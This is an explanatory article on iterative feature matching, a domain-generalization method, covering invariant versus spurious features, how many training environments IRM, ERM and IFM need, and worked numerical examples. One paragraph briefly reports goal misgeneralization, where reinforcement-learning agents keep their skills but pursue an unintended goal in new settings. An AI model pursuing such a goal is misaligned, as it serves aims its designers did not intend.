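# Iterative feature matching: learning invariant features from logarithmically many training environments

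## What are invariant and spurious features, and why does the number of environments matter?

Iterative feature matching (IFM) is an algorithm for training a classifier on labelled data from several sources so that it stays accurate on data from a new source, a problem known as domain generalization. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) proved in *Iterative Feature Matching* that, in a simple mathematical model, IFM succeeds with far fewer sources than two standard methods need.

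Hospitals are a common example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on a third system in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two training systems apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, and a network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The jointly trained network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and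 0.733 within the NIH.

Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A tenfold difference raised the score at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so 0.815 is a rough figure, and two of the study's five comparisons between home and outside hospitals showed no significant drop. Still, all six radiology models covered by a 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, did somewhat worse on outside data.

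The same problem occurs with animal photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial image classifier recognised cows on an Alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. They measured the effect using images from motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. A network trained on ten camera locations misclassified 19.06% of animal images from those locations and 41.04% from nine new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than twice as high, so scenery is probably not the only thing that varies between cameras.

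### Environments and features

A training environment is one source of labelled data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) largely introduced this literature to the idea of using information about which source each example came from. In its thought experiment, a network trained to tell cows from camels labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which is a clue that grass is not part of what makes a cow. Engineers usually lose this clue because they shuffle all their data together before training.

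Given the label, an invariant feature has the same distribution in every environment, while a spurious feature's distribution changes from one environment to another. For example, the shape of a cow is meant to be invariant and the colour of the ground spurious. Spurious features can be less visible in a hospital. *Toward universal representations of the living* (2026) gives the example of an early-warning system for deteriorating patients that relies on how often staff order laboratory tests and check on a patient, habits that differ between hospitals.

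In statistics, "spurious" often describes a correlation without a causal link, but the features here may well have one, since the label itself may cause them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) call them "environmental" for that reason in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Chen and colleagues use "spurious" for the same features, which carry real information about the label in each training environment, though the amount or kind of information varies between environments.

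### The data model

Chen and colleagues take their model, with one change, from Rosenfeld and colleagues. Each example has a label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability (sick or healthy, say). Given the label, nature draws r invariant features Z₁ and d_s spurious features Z₂ from Gaussian distributions, independently of each other, and the learner sees only a mixture of them, X:

- Z₁ given Y ~ N(Y·μ₁, Σ₁), the same in every environment
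- Z₂ given Y ~ N(Y·μ₂ᵉ, Σ₂ᵉ), where the superscript e marks quantities that depend on the environment
- X = SZ, where Z stacks Z₁ on top of Z₂ and S is a fixed square matrix with d = r + d_s rows

The features have mean μ for sick patients and −μ for healthy ones, with covariance Σ. There are typically far more spurious features (d_s) than invariant ones (r). Rosenfeld and colleagues let the spurious covariance differ between environments only by a scale factor. Chen and colleagues allow any covariance in each environment and add random noise to it, which is called the smoothed covariance assumption.

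The matrix S can mix invariant and spurious features, so the learner can't always isolate the invariant ones by deleting columns of the data. Suppose Z₁ is invariant, Z₂ is spurious, and the learner observes X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₁ − Z₂. Dropping either observation doesn't help because both contain Z₂, but their sum, 2Z₁, does not. In general, the learner has to find the right linear combinations of its measurements without ever seeing Z.

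The goal is to find the invariant predictor w*, the best classifier that uses only invariant features. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·X. Since w·X = (Sᵀw)·Z, this is the same as putting weights β = Sᵀw on the hidden features. The invariant predictor is the w for which β equals Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ on the invariant features and zero on the spurious ones. Within any given hospital, w* is less accurate than the best classifier, which also uses the spurious features because they are informative there.

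### Accuracy when the correlation reverses

Chen and colleagues test a classifier by pairing each training environment with a test environment that has the same parameters, except that the spurious mean changes sign from μ₂ᵉ to −μ₂ᵉ. A measurement that was high in sick patients at the training hospital is then low in sick patients at the test hospital.

Accuracy in this model has a closed form. For a patient with Y = +1, the score β·Z is a Gaussian number with mean β·μ and variance βᵀΣβ, where μ and Σ collect the means and covariances of all the features in that environment. The classifier is right when the score is positive, and the case Y = −1 is the mirror image. Hence

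accuracy = Φ( β·μ / √(βᵀΣβ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing, so only their direction matters.

Take one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 2 and variance 1. When features are independent, the best weight for each is its mean divided by its variance, so the most accurate classifier in training has weights (1, 2). Its score has mean 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 and variance 1 + 4 = 5, and its accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7%. After the flip the mean of the score becomes 1 − 4 = −3, the variance stays at 5, and accuracy falls to Φ(−1.34), or 9.0%. The invariant feature alone gives Φ(1), or 84.1%, before and after. Smaller weights on the spurious feature do proportionate damage:

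| Weight on the invariant feature | Weight on the spurious feature | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

The flip is a deliberately harsh test. Rosenfeld and colleagues aim for good performance in the worst case over unseen environments, since existing methods already minimize the average. Whether to optimize for the worst case depends on how often correlations reverse. In the example, if every new hospital either resembled the training hospital or had the reversed mean, the weights (1, 2) would still be more accurate on average than the invariant predictor as long as fewer than about one hospital in six were reversed. The invariant predictor loses 14.6 points of accuracy on hospitals like the training hospital in exchange for protection on reversed ones.

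Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended, call the analogous failure in agents goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, such as one that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. It compares these agents with supervised models that use unreliable features. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the underlying ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. The IFM theorem concerns linear classifiers in the model above and does not extend to agents or their goals.

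### Three ways to train

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, pools the environments and picks the classifier with the lowest average training loss. This objective does not distinguish stable correlations from unstable ones, and with the single environment in the example, ERM learns the weights (1, 2).

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns a featurizer, a function that turns the raw input into a smaller set of features. IRM requires that a single classifier on those features be optimal in every training environment. Among the featurizer and classifier pairs that meet this condition, IRM takes the one with the lowest average loss. The condition is hard to optimize because checking it means solving a training problem inside each environment, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that grows as the shared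 classifier departs from the optimum in any environment.

Feature matching chooses a featurizer so that the projected features have the same distribution, given the label, in all the environments compared. In the linear model, the featurizer is a matrix U with orthonormal rows (of unit length and mutually perpendicular), which rules out the trivial solution of shrinking every feature to zero. Because the features are Gaussian, their distributions match when their means and covariances match. CORAL (correlation alignment), a widely used feature matching method, adds a penalty for differences in means and covariances to the usual training loss. In the NeurIPS 2022 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues count matching methods among the best performers on common domain generalization benchmarks and set out to provide the guarantee that these methods lacked.

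IRM requires the label given the features to behave the same way in every environment, at least on average, whereas feature matching requires this of the features given the label. Suppose hospital A is the example above, with a spurious mean of 2 and variance of 1, and hospital B has a spurious mean of 4 and variance of 2. The best weight on the spurious feature is 2/1 = 2 in A and 4/2 = 2 in B, so the weights (1, 2) are optimal in both hospitals and satisfy IRM's condition despite using the spurious feature. IRM favors these weights over the invariant feature alone because their loss is lower, but after the flip their accuracy is 9.0% in A and 1.0% in B. Feature matching rejects the spurious feature because its mean is 2 in one hospital and 4 in the other.

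A single spurious feature would look invariant across the training environments only by a contrived coincidence. With many spurious features, the learner can find a mixture that looks invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that such mixtures exist whenever there are at most as many environments as spurious dimensions and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent.

Feature matching can also fail by discarding a feature that causes the label, as an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. Let X₁ have variance σ², and let Y be X₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, with σ² equal to 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in both environments, so IRM keeps it. But a method that requires features to have equal distributions across environments discards X₁, because its variance differs between them. Arjovsky and colleagues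 raise this objection against methods that match features without regard to the label, but it also applies to matching within each label, because the variance of X₁ given Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other.

The model of Chen and colleagues excludes this situation because it assumes that invariant features have a fixed distribution given the label. Their theorem therefore supports using feature matching on data that meet this assumption, but it doesn't show that real data do. Conditioning on the label does solve one practical problem. When 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia at one hospital and 1.2% at another, even a perfect sign of pneumonia appears at very different rates overall, and matching without regard to the label would penalize it.

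### Counting environments

Spurious features can't be identified from a single environment, because there is nothing to compare it with. With two environments, we can detect any single feature whose distribution differs between them, but a combination of spurious features may still match. Suppose two independent spurious features both have mean 1 in two hospitals, with variances 1 and 3 in one hospital and 3 and 1 in the other. Each feature fails the matching test, but their sum passes because it has mean 2 and variance 4 in both hospitals. A classifier that relies on the sum will fail when the means reverse sign. Adding a third hospital, where the variances are 2 and 5, rules out the sum because its variance there is 7. With hundreds of spurious features, many such combinations are possible, so the question is how many environments it takes to eliminate them all.

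Chen and colleagues define an algorithm's environment complexity as the number of environments it needs to find the invariant predictor, given unlimited data from each. Rosenfeld and colleagues explain that assuming unlimited data isolates the behaviour of the training objectives from the effects of finite samples. A learner with unlimited X-rays from one hospital knows that hospital's distribution exactly but can still be wrong about the next one. Under this assumption, only the number of hospitals is limited. In practice, however, hospitals also hold limited records, and estimating how hundreds of measurements vary together takes a lot of them.

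Environments are scarce in practice. Zech and colleagues had data from three hospital systems. Chen and colleagues point out that the benchmarks PACS, VLCS and DomainNet, which collect images in several styles or from several sources, contain four to six environments each. The differences in style between those environments probably span many dimensions. Such data has too few environments for an algorithm that needs more environments than spurious dimensions, and both ERM and IRM can fail when they have fewer than that. IFM needs a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of d_s, the number of spurious dimensions. If d_s rises from a thousand to a million, a linear requirement grows a thousandfold, while a logarithmic one roughly doubles.

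## Why do standard methods need about as many environments as spurious dimensions?

IRM accepts a feature only if the same classifier weight is best for it in every training environment, so each new environment adds one condition. A mixture of d_s spurious features has d_s adjustable coefficients. With d_s environments or fewer, some choice of coefficients can usually meet all the conditions, and IRM then accepts a feature it should reject. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this for spurious features that are all equally noisy, and Chen and colleagues proved a version for arbitrary covariances. ERM has no such test and can keep using spurious features however many environments it is trained on.

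### IRM with equally noisy spurious features

In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the spurious features within hospital e are independent and share a single variance σ_e². Consider a feature p·Z₂, a mixture of the spurious features with coefficients p, where p has length 1. Among sick patients at hospital e, this feature has mean p·μ₂ᵉ and variance σ_e². Its best weight is the mean divided by the variance, so it passes IRM's test if there is some constant c for which

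p·μ₂ᵉ = c·σ_e² in every training environment e

These are E linear equations in the d_s coefficients of p. They have a solution whenever E ≤ d_s and the mean vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others). Setting c to 1 and solving for p gives a solution, and rescaling p to length 1 changes only c.

Suppose there are two spurious features and two hospitals. Hospital A has spurious mean (1, 0) and variance 1, and hospital B has spurious mean (0, 1) and variance 2. The equations give p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 2, or (0.447, 0.894) after rescaling to unit length. The mixture of the two features with these weights has mean 0.447 and variance 1 in A, and mean 0.894 and variance 2 in B, so its best weight is 0.447 in both hospitals.

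IRM can keep the invariant features alongside this mixture. If there is one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1, the optimal classifier in both hospitals puts a weight of 1 on it and 0.447 on the mixture. This classifier is 86.3% accurate in A and 88.2% in B, compared with 84.1% for the invariant predictor. When the spurious means change sign, the classifier's accuracy falls to 76.7% and 69.4%. In general, the mixture carries information about the label that the invariant features lack, so adding it always lowers the training loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that when E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, the best solution to IRM's problem uses spurious features.

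Adding hospital C, with spurious mean (1, 1) and variance 1, makes IRM reject the mixture, because the mixture's best weight there is 1.342. No other mixture of the two spurious features can replace it, because A and B already fix the ratio of p₁ to p₂.

When there are fewer environments (E) than spurious dimensions (d_s), the spurious mixtures that pass form a space of dimension d_s + 1 − E. With four hospitals and 100 spurious features, that space has 97 dimensions. In 96 of them, the mixture has mean zero in all four hospitals, so the best weight on it is zero. The remaining dimension is the solution p, which predicts the label.

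Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier using only p·Z₂ can be more accurate than the invariant predictor. This happens in every training environment where σ_e·c is greater than ‖μ₁‖/σ₁, the length of the invariant mean divided by the invariant features' standard deviation. The example above doesn't meet this condition, since the mixture alone is 67.3% accurate in A and 73.6% in B. In their simulations, however, the condition usually held until the number of environments was close to d_s − r.

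Stricter versions of IRM have the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the average label, given the features, be the same across environments, while several later methods require the label's whole probability distribution to be the same. The mixture meets this stricter requirement too, because the log-odds that a patient is sick, given only the mixture's value, are 2c times that value in every training hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to these variants.

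Before this work, there was only an upper bound on the number of environments IRM needs. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that IRM succeeds with enough environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated that the proof requires more than d_s + d_s/r of them, or at least 41 for 30 spurious and 3 invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often sufficient in their experiments. They suspected that only the invariant features could match across two environments in those problems. The new lower bound shows that no proof could reduce the number below d_s + 1 in general, although particular problems may need fewer.

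### Just past the threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove the converse, that IRM recovers the invariant predictor once E exceeds d_s, under conditions they describe as mild. One of these conditions can't hold with exactly d_s + 1 environments. It requires a certain ratio, computed from the variances and the coefficients that express one mean in terms of the others, to differ between at least two environments. With d_s + 1 means in general position, there is only one linear relation among them, and the ratio is the same for every environment.

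IRM can fail even with one more environment than spurious dimensions. Take one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 2 and variance 1 in the first hospital and mean 3 and variance 2 in the second. The single feature 1.618·Z₁ + Z₂ has mean and variance both equal to 3.618 in the first hospital and 4.618 in the second, so its best weight is 1 in each and it passes IRM's test. It is 97.1% and 98.4% accurate in training, so IRM will choose it over the invariant predictor, which is 84.1% accurate. After the spurious means change sign, its accuracy falls to 42.0% and 26.0%. Mixing in the invariant feature gives the learner one more number to adjust, and a third hospital is needed to constrain it. Such a mixture doesn't always exist at d_s + 1 environments, and for large d_s one extra environment hardly matters.

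Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% in familiar environments. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed badly when the spurious means were negated. With more than six, it did much better and came close to the invariant predictor. They did only five runs, and training was unstable. It often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty and learning rate carefully.

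### IRM with arbitrary covariances

Under the smoothed covariance assumption, the variance of a mixture u·Z₂ is uᵀΣ₂ᵉu and depends on the direction of u. This gives the learner more information for telling spurious features apart, and IFM uses it to get by with logarithmically many environments. It could have helped IRM as well. Chen and colleagues show that it doesn't help enough. Their Theorem 4.3 states that if E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, there is a nonzero u with

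uᵀΣ₂ᵉu = uᵀμ₂ᵉ in every training environment e

The left side is the variance of the mixture and the right side is its mean. When they are equal, the best weight is 1. (Asking for a best weight of 1 rather than some other constant loses nothing, because rescaling u changes the weight.)

These equations are quadratic in u, so linear algebra no longer settles whether they have a solution. With two spurious features, the points u that satisfy the equation for one hospital form an ellipse. Every ellipse passes through the origin, since u = 0 makes both sides zero. The origin doesn't help, because it stands for a feature that is always zero, so we need to know whether the ellipses also meet somewhere else.

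Keep hospital A as before, with covariance I (the identity matrix) and mean (1, 0). Change the covariance of hospital B to diag(1, 2), so that its first spurious feature has variance 1 and its second has variance 2, and keep its mean at (0, 1). The two conditions are

- hospital A: u₁² + u₂² = u₁
- hospital B: u₁² + 2u₂² = u₂

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives u₁ = u₂ − u₂². Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by u₂, which removes the solution at the origin, gives u₂³ − 2u₂² + 3u₂ − 1 = 0. This cubic has one real root, u₂ ≈ 0.430, so u₁ ≈ 0.245. The mixture 0.245 times the first spurious feature plus 0.430 times the second has mean and variance both equal to 0.245 in A and 0.430 in B.

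A parity argument shows, without solving any equations, that the two ellipses meet at a second point. Two closed curves cross an even number of times, not counting points where they only touch, because a curve that enters the region inside the other has to come out again. The ellipses cross at the origin because each one runs perpendicular to its hospital's mean vector there, and the two means point along different lines. They must therefore cross at least once more.

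The argument carries over to higher dimensions. With three spurious features and three hospitals, each condition describes an ellipsoid, a closed surface like a stretched sphere. Two ellipsoids through the origin generally meet in one or more closed loops, which cross the third ellipsoid an even number of times in total. Since they cross it at the origin, they also cross it at another point. The same argument works for d_s spurious features and d_s hospitals, because d_s − 1 of the ellipsoids generally meet in closed loops. If there are fewer than d_s hospitals, we can invent enough extra ones to reach d_s, and the solution for the enlarged set also works for the real hospitals.

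The word "generally" allows for cases in which surfaces touch without crossing. Chen and colleagues show that these cases have probability zero when the covariances are drawn at random from a distribution with a density. They handle the remaining sets of covariances by approximating each with a sequence of well-behaved sets, which all have nonzero solutions, and following those solutions to a limit. The limit is also nonzero, because the solutions cannot shrink to the origin. Very close to the origin, the quadratic term uᵀΣu is negligible, so u would have to be almost perpendicular to every mean vector, and no direction is perpendicular to d_s linearly independent vectors in d_s dimensions.

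An additional hospital would generally eliminate the purely spurious solutions. The d_s ellipsoids usually meet at only a finite number of points, and its ellipsoid would typically pass through none of them except the origin.

Theorem 4.3 shows only that a purely spurious feature passing IRM's test exists. IRM chooses it over the invariant features only if its training loss is lower, which Chen and colleagues expect when the spurious features have greater magnitude than the invariant ones. In the example, IRM would not make that swap. But it doesn't have to choose between them. Because the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label, a classifier that uses both Z₁ and u·Z₂ also has the same best weights in every hospital, and it always has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. This is the step that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, and it works here without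 change. With the same invariant feature as before, the accuracies are:

| Features used | Training, A | Training, B | After the flip, A | After the flip, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Spurious mixture only | 69.0% | 74.4% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Both | 86.8% | 88.4% | 75.1% | 68.3% |

Under the conditions of Theorem 4.3, the invariant predictor is never IRM's best solution, although the loss from using the spurious mixture may be modest.

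### ERM

For ERM, Chen and colleagues prove a conditional result, Theorem 4.2. Suppose the invariant features have covariance σ₁²I, and the spurious features in each hospital have covariance σ₂²I plus the random noise G_eG_eᵀ. Then any linear classifier with a training accuracy of at least

Φ( 2‖μ₁‖ / min(σ₁, σ₂) )

in every environment is wrong at least half the time in every test environment where the spurious mean has changed sign.

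The proof is short. Let β₁ and β₂ be the classifier's weights on the invariant and spurious hidden features, scaled so that the combined vector (β₁, β₂) has length 1.

1. In training environment e, the score of a sick patient has mean β₁·μ₁ + β₂·μ₂ᵉ. Its standard deviation is at least min(σ₁, σ₂), because the random noise can only add variance.
2. The accuracy is Φ of the mean divided by the standard deviation. If the accuracy reaches the threshold, the mean must be at least 2‖μ₁‖.
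3. The invariant part β₁·μ₁ is at most ‖μ₁‖, so the spurious part β₂·μ₂ᵉ must be at least as large as the invariant part.
4. After the flip, the mean is β₁·μ₁ − β₂·μ₂ᵉ, which is zero or negative. The accuracy is therefore at most one half.

A classifier that does far better in training than the invariant features allow must rely mostly on the spurious features.

The theorem's premise is demanding. If ‖μ₁‖ = √3 and σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, the theorem applies only to classifiers that reach 99.97% accuracy in every training environment, while the invariant features alone give 95.8%. A classifier with 99% accuracy could therefore rely heavily on spurious features without contradicting the theorem. Chen and colleagues consider the premise reasonable because spurious features far outnumber invariant ones. For example, the threshold is only 54.4% if σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and the squared length of the mean is spread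 evenly over 1,000 features, of which 3 are invariant.

However, this estimate leaves out the random noise. The matrix G_eG_eᵀ adds a variance of about d_s in a typical direction, or about 1,000 here, and a spurious mean of length 1 gives an accuracy of only about 51% against that much noise. ERM can favor less noisy directions, but the noise is independent across hospitals, so a direction with little noise in one hospital usually has more in the others. The premise is more plausible when the spurious means are large enough to stand out from the noise. The theorem also doesn't apply to the Gaussian data in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The spurious covariance there is only the random part, so σ₂ is zero and no classifier can reach the threshold, though ERM still did much worse than IFM.

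Theorem 4.2 assumes E ≤ d_s, but the printed proof never uses this because the argument above works for each environment separately. The condition affects whether any classifier can satisfy the theorem's premise. When the spurious means are linearly independent, which requires E ≤ d_s, some direction β₂ always has the same positive product with all of them, so one set of weights can exploit the spurious features in every hospital. In the two-hospital example, the direction (1, 1) has mean 1 in both. If the spurious means were ten times larger, a classifier using that direction alone would exceed 99.97% accuracy in both hospitals and be almost always wrong after the flip.

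Adding environments can make the means conflict. If a third hospital has mean (−10, −10), any direction that helps in the first two hurts in the third. But if its mean is (10, 10), the same classifier still succeeds in training and fails after the flip. So having more than d_s environments doesn't guarantee that ERM will ignore spurious features.

ERM finds the invariant predictor exactly when the spurious means average to zero over the training environments. Call this average m. Adding a small weight vector ε on the spurious features to the invariant predictor changes the average logistic loss (a standard training loss for classifiers) by −κ·(ε·m) to first order, where κ is a positive constant. If m isn't zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so ERM finds a different predictor. If m is zero, no direction improves the loss at the invariant predictor, and because the loss is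 convex, that predictor minimizes it.

Linearly independent means can't average to zero, so ERM always misses the invariant predictor when it has d_s or fewer environments with such means. With more than d_s environments, the average can be zero, but only by exact coincidence. If the spurious means vary randomly around zero, more environments bring the average closer to zero. If a spurious feature is higher in sick patients at every hospital, as in most of the examples so far, ERM will use it even with a thousand hospitals. ERM therefore needs at least d_s + 1 environments, and that usually isn't enough.

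Chen and colleagues softened their description of these results between versions. In the 2021 abstract, they wrote that ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" when the number of environments grows more slowly than d_s. In the NeurIPS version, they wrote that the methods "can fail to find the optimal invariant predictor", which is closer to what the two theorems prove.

### Counting with means alone

Methods other than IRM also need about d_s environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) presents methods that look directly for the space of spurious directions. One of them uses only the mean of the examples in a class, which differs between environments because of the spurious features. E environments give E means, and so at most E − 1 independent differences. The method needs d_s independent differences to cover every spurious direction, so it needs d_s + 1 environments.

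With k classes, each class contributes its own differences between environments, so the number of environments needed falls to d_s/k + 1, with d_s/k rounded up. For 30 spurious dimensions, a method needs 31 environments if it uses one class and 4 if it uses ten. The two classes in the model of Chen and colleagues don't reduce this number, because their means are mirror images and move along the same line.

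For 30 spurious features, the covariance matrix has 465 distinct entries, while the mean vector has only 30. IRM's test uses the covariance only through the ratio of a feature's mean to its variance, which is why the mixture (0.245, 0.430) passes. Feature matching rejects it because its variance is 0.245 in one hospital and 0.430 in the other.

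## How does iterative feature matching work, step by step?

IFM looks for linear combinations of the measurements whose covariance, given the label, is the same in every hospital of a small group. It discards everything else, repeats the test on new hospitals, and trains a classifier once only the invariant features remain. In the NeurIPS version by Chen and colleagues, the algorithm needs data from E environments, the number r of invariant dimensions, and a list of how many environments to use in each round. It starts with all d measurements, so r₀ = d. Each round t has four steps:

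1. Take a group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest dimension r_t for which some matrix U_t with r_t orthonormal rows gives the projected features the same covariance matrix in every environment of the group.
3. Replace the current features with the r_t projected ones.
4. Stop if r_t equals r. Otherwise, start another round.

The algorithm then trains a classifier on the r remaining features by minimizing the average loss over all E environments. This is ordinary ERM, but it finds the invariant predictor because no spurious features are left.

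### A worked example

Suppose S is the identity matrix, so the learner sees the hidden features directly. There are three of them: x₁ is invariant, and x₂ and x₃ are spurious. Among sick patients, x₁ has mean 1 and x₂ and x₃ have mean 2 in every hospital. The features are independent given the label, and their variances are:

| Feature | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
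| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₃ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| s = (x₂ + x₃)/√2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Round 1 compares hospitals 1 and 2. IFM can keep x₁ and s, because each has the same variance in both hospitals and the two are uncorrelated in both. It can't keep all three dimensions, because x₂ and x₃ have different variances in the two hospitals. So r₁ = 2, and the rows of U₁ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.707, 0.707).

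The difference (x₂ − x₃)/√2 also has variance 2.5 in both hospitals, so IFM could have kept it instead of s. IFM can't keep both, because a match also requires equal covariances between features, and theirs is 1.5 in hospital 1 and −1.5 in hospital 2.

If training stopped here, the best classifier on x₁ and the surviving direction s would be 98.0% accurate in hospitals 1 and 2, but 14.2% accurate after the spurious means change sign.

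Round 2 compares hospitals 3 and 4, where s has variances 1.5 and 2.5. Any mixture that includes s also has unequal variances, so only x₁ passes. This gives r₂ = 1 and U₂ = (1, 0), and the product U₂U₁ is (1, 0, 0), which picks out x₁. Since r = 1, the algorithm stops and trains a classifier on x₁ alone. This classifier is 84.1% accurate before and after the flip.

IFM kept s because it matches in hospitals 1 and 2, so comparing them again would not have removed it. Testing s requires a hospital that IFM did not use to choose it.

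With two hospitals, the size of the largest match can be calculated from the eigenvalues of the difference matrix, which is the first hospital's covariance minus the second's. (The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries.) A positive eigenvalue marks a direction with more variance in the first hospital, and a negative one marks a direction with more variance in the second. Mixing one direction of each kind in the right proportions cancels the difference. The largest match therefore has as many dimensions as there are zero eigenvalues, plus the number of positive or negative eigenvalues, whichever is smaller. In round 1 the eigenvalues are 0, 3 and −3, so the largest match has 1 + 1 = 2 dimensions. In round 2 they are 0 and −1, so it has 1 + 0 = 1.

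### Why the largest dimension?

In round 1, x₁ and s are each a one-dimensional match on their own. If IFM accepted any one-dimensional match, it might keep s and discard x₁. Since r = 1, it would then stop and train a classifier on s, which would be 96.3% accurate in hospitals 1 and 2 but 3.7% accurate after the flip. In general, a later round can't recover an invariant feature that an earlier round projected away.

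The largest match always contains every invariant direction, as Chen and colleagues prove in the appendix to their 2021 version. Let B be the columns of S that correspond to the spurious features. The covariance matrices of X in two hospitals differ by BΔBᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the spurious covariances. If a direction u is perpendicular to every column of B, then uᵀB = 0, so the variance of u·X and its covariance with any other combination of the measurements are the same in both hospitals. Adding u to a match therefore produces another match, so a match that lacks u can't be the largest.

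There are r independent directions of this kind, and projecting onto all of them keeps all the information in the invariant features. In the earlier example, where the learner observes Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ − Z₂, B is the column (1, −1), and projecting the observations onto the perpendicular direction (1, 1)/√2 gives √2·Z₁.

Maximizing the dimension preserves the invariant features, and comparing new environments removes the spurious ones. IFM can keep some spurious directions for several rounds without harm, as long as it removes them all before it trains the classifier.

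### Two versions of the algorithm

The 2021 version divides the environments into fixed groups before it starts and takes a decreasing list of target dimensions as input. For the theorem, Chen and colleagues choose targets that halve the number of spurious dimensions each time. With 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, the dimensions could be 35, 19, 11, 7, 5 and 3. The last group contains three environments.

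A fixed target can be impossible to reach. Suppose the targets in the example are 3, 2 and 1, and round 1 uses hospitals 3 and 4. The eigenvalues of the difference matrix are then 0, −1 and −1, so only x₁ matches. This is the right answer, but the listed algorithm requires a second matching direction, which doesn't exist.

The NeurIPS version avoids this by using binary search in each round to find the dimension, between 1 and r_{t−1}. It draws each group at random from the unused environments. Binary search works because deleting a row from a match leaves a smaller match, so if a given size is possible, every smaller size is too. Starting from 35 dimensions, the search needs at most six trials. In the example, this version would finish in one round if it drew hospitals 3 and 4 first.

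Both versions require r in advance. If we set r to 2 in the example, the NeurIPS version stops after round 1 and keeps s. If we set r too low, that version never reaches its stopping point and eventually runs out of environments, because the largest match always contains all the invariant directions.

In their 2021 version, Chen and colleagues suggest choosing r by holding out some training environments for validation. They don't specify what to measure on them, and accuracy can be misleading. Suppose we train on hospitals 1 and 2 and hold out hospital 3. The classifier on x₁ and s is 99.3% accurate on hospital 3, compared with 84.1% for a classifier on x₁ alone, because the spurious means are the same in all the hospitals. We would therefore keep s if we chose by accuracy. Comparing covariances would be a better check, since s has variance 1.5 in hospital 3 instead of 2.5.

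### Finding the match in practice

With two hospitals, we can build the largest match directly from the eigenvectors of the difference matrix. With more, the conditions are a system of quadratic equations that generally has no such shortcut. Chen and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient descent, which starts from a random matrix and improves it in small steps. For each candidate dimension, they minimize

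Σ ‖U(Σᵉ − Σᵉ′)Uᵀ‖² + λ‖UᵀU − I‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of environments in the group, Σᵉ is the covariance of the current features in environment e, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The first term measures the mismatch between environments. The second, with weight λ, is meant to keep the rows of U orthonormal. If the objective gets within a small tolerance of zero, the candidate dimension passes.

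The second term contains an error. When U has fewer rows than columns, UᵀU can't equal the identity, so the printed penalty is always at least λ times the number of dimensions removed. No candidate that reduces the number of feature dimensions would ever pass. The penalty should use UUᵀ, which equals the identity when the rows of U are orthonormal. Chen and colleagues give this form for their experiments.

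Even with the correct penalty, the objective is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. If U brings the objective to zero, so does −U. A convex objective would then also be zero at their average, the zero matrix, but the penalty there is positive.

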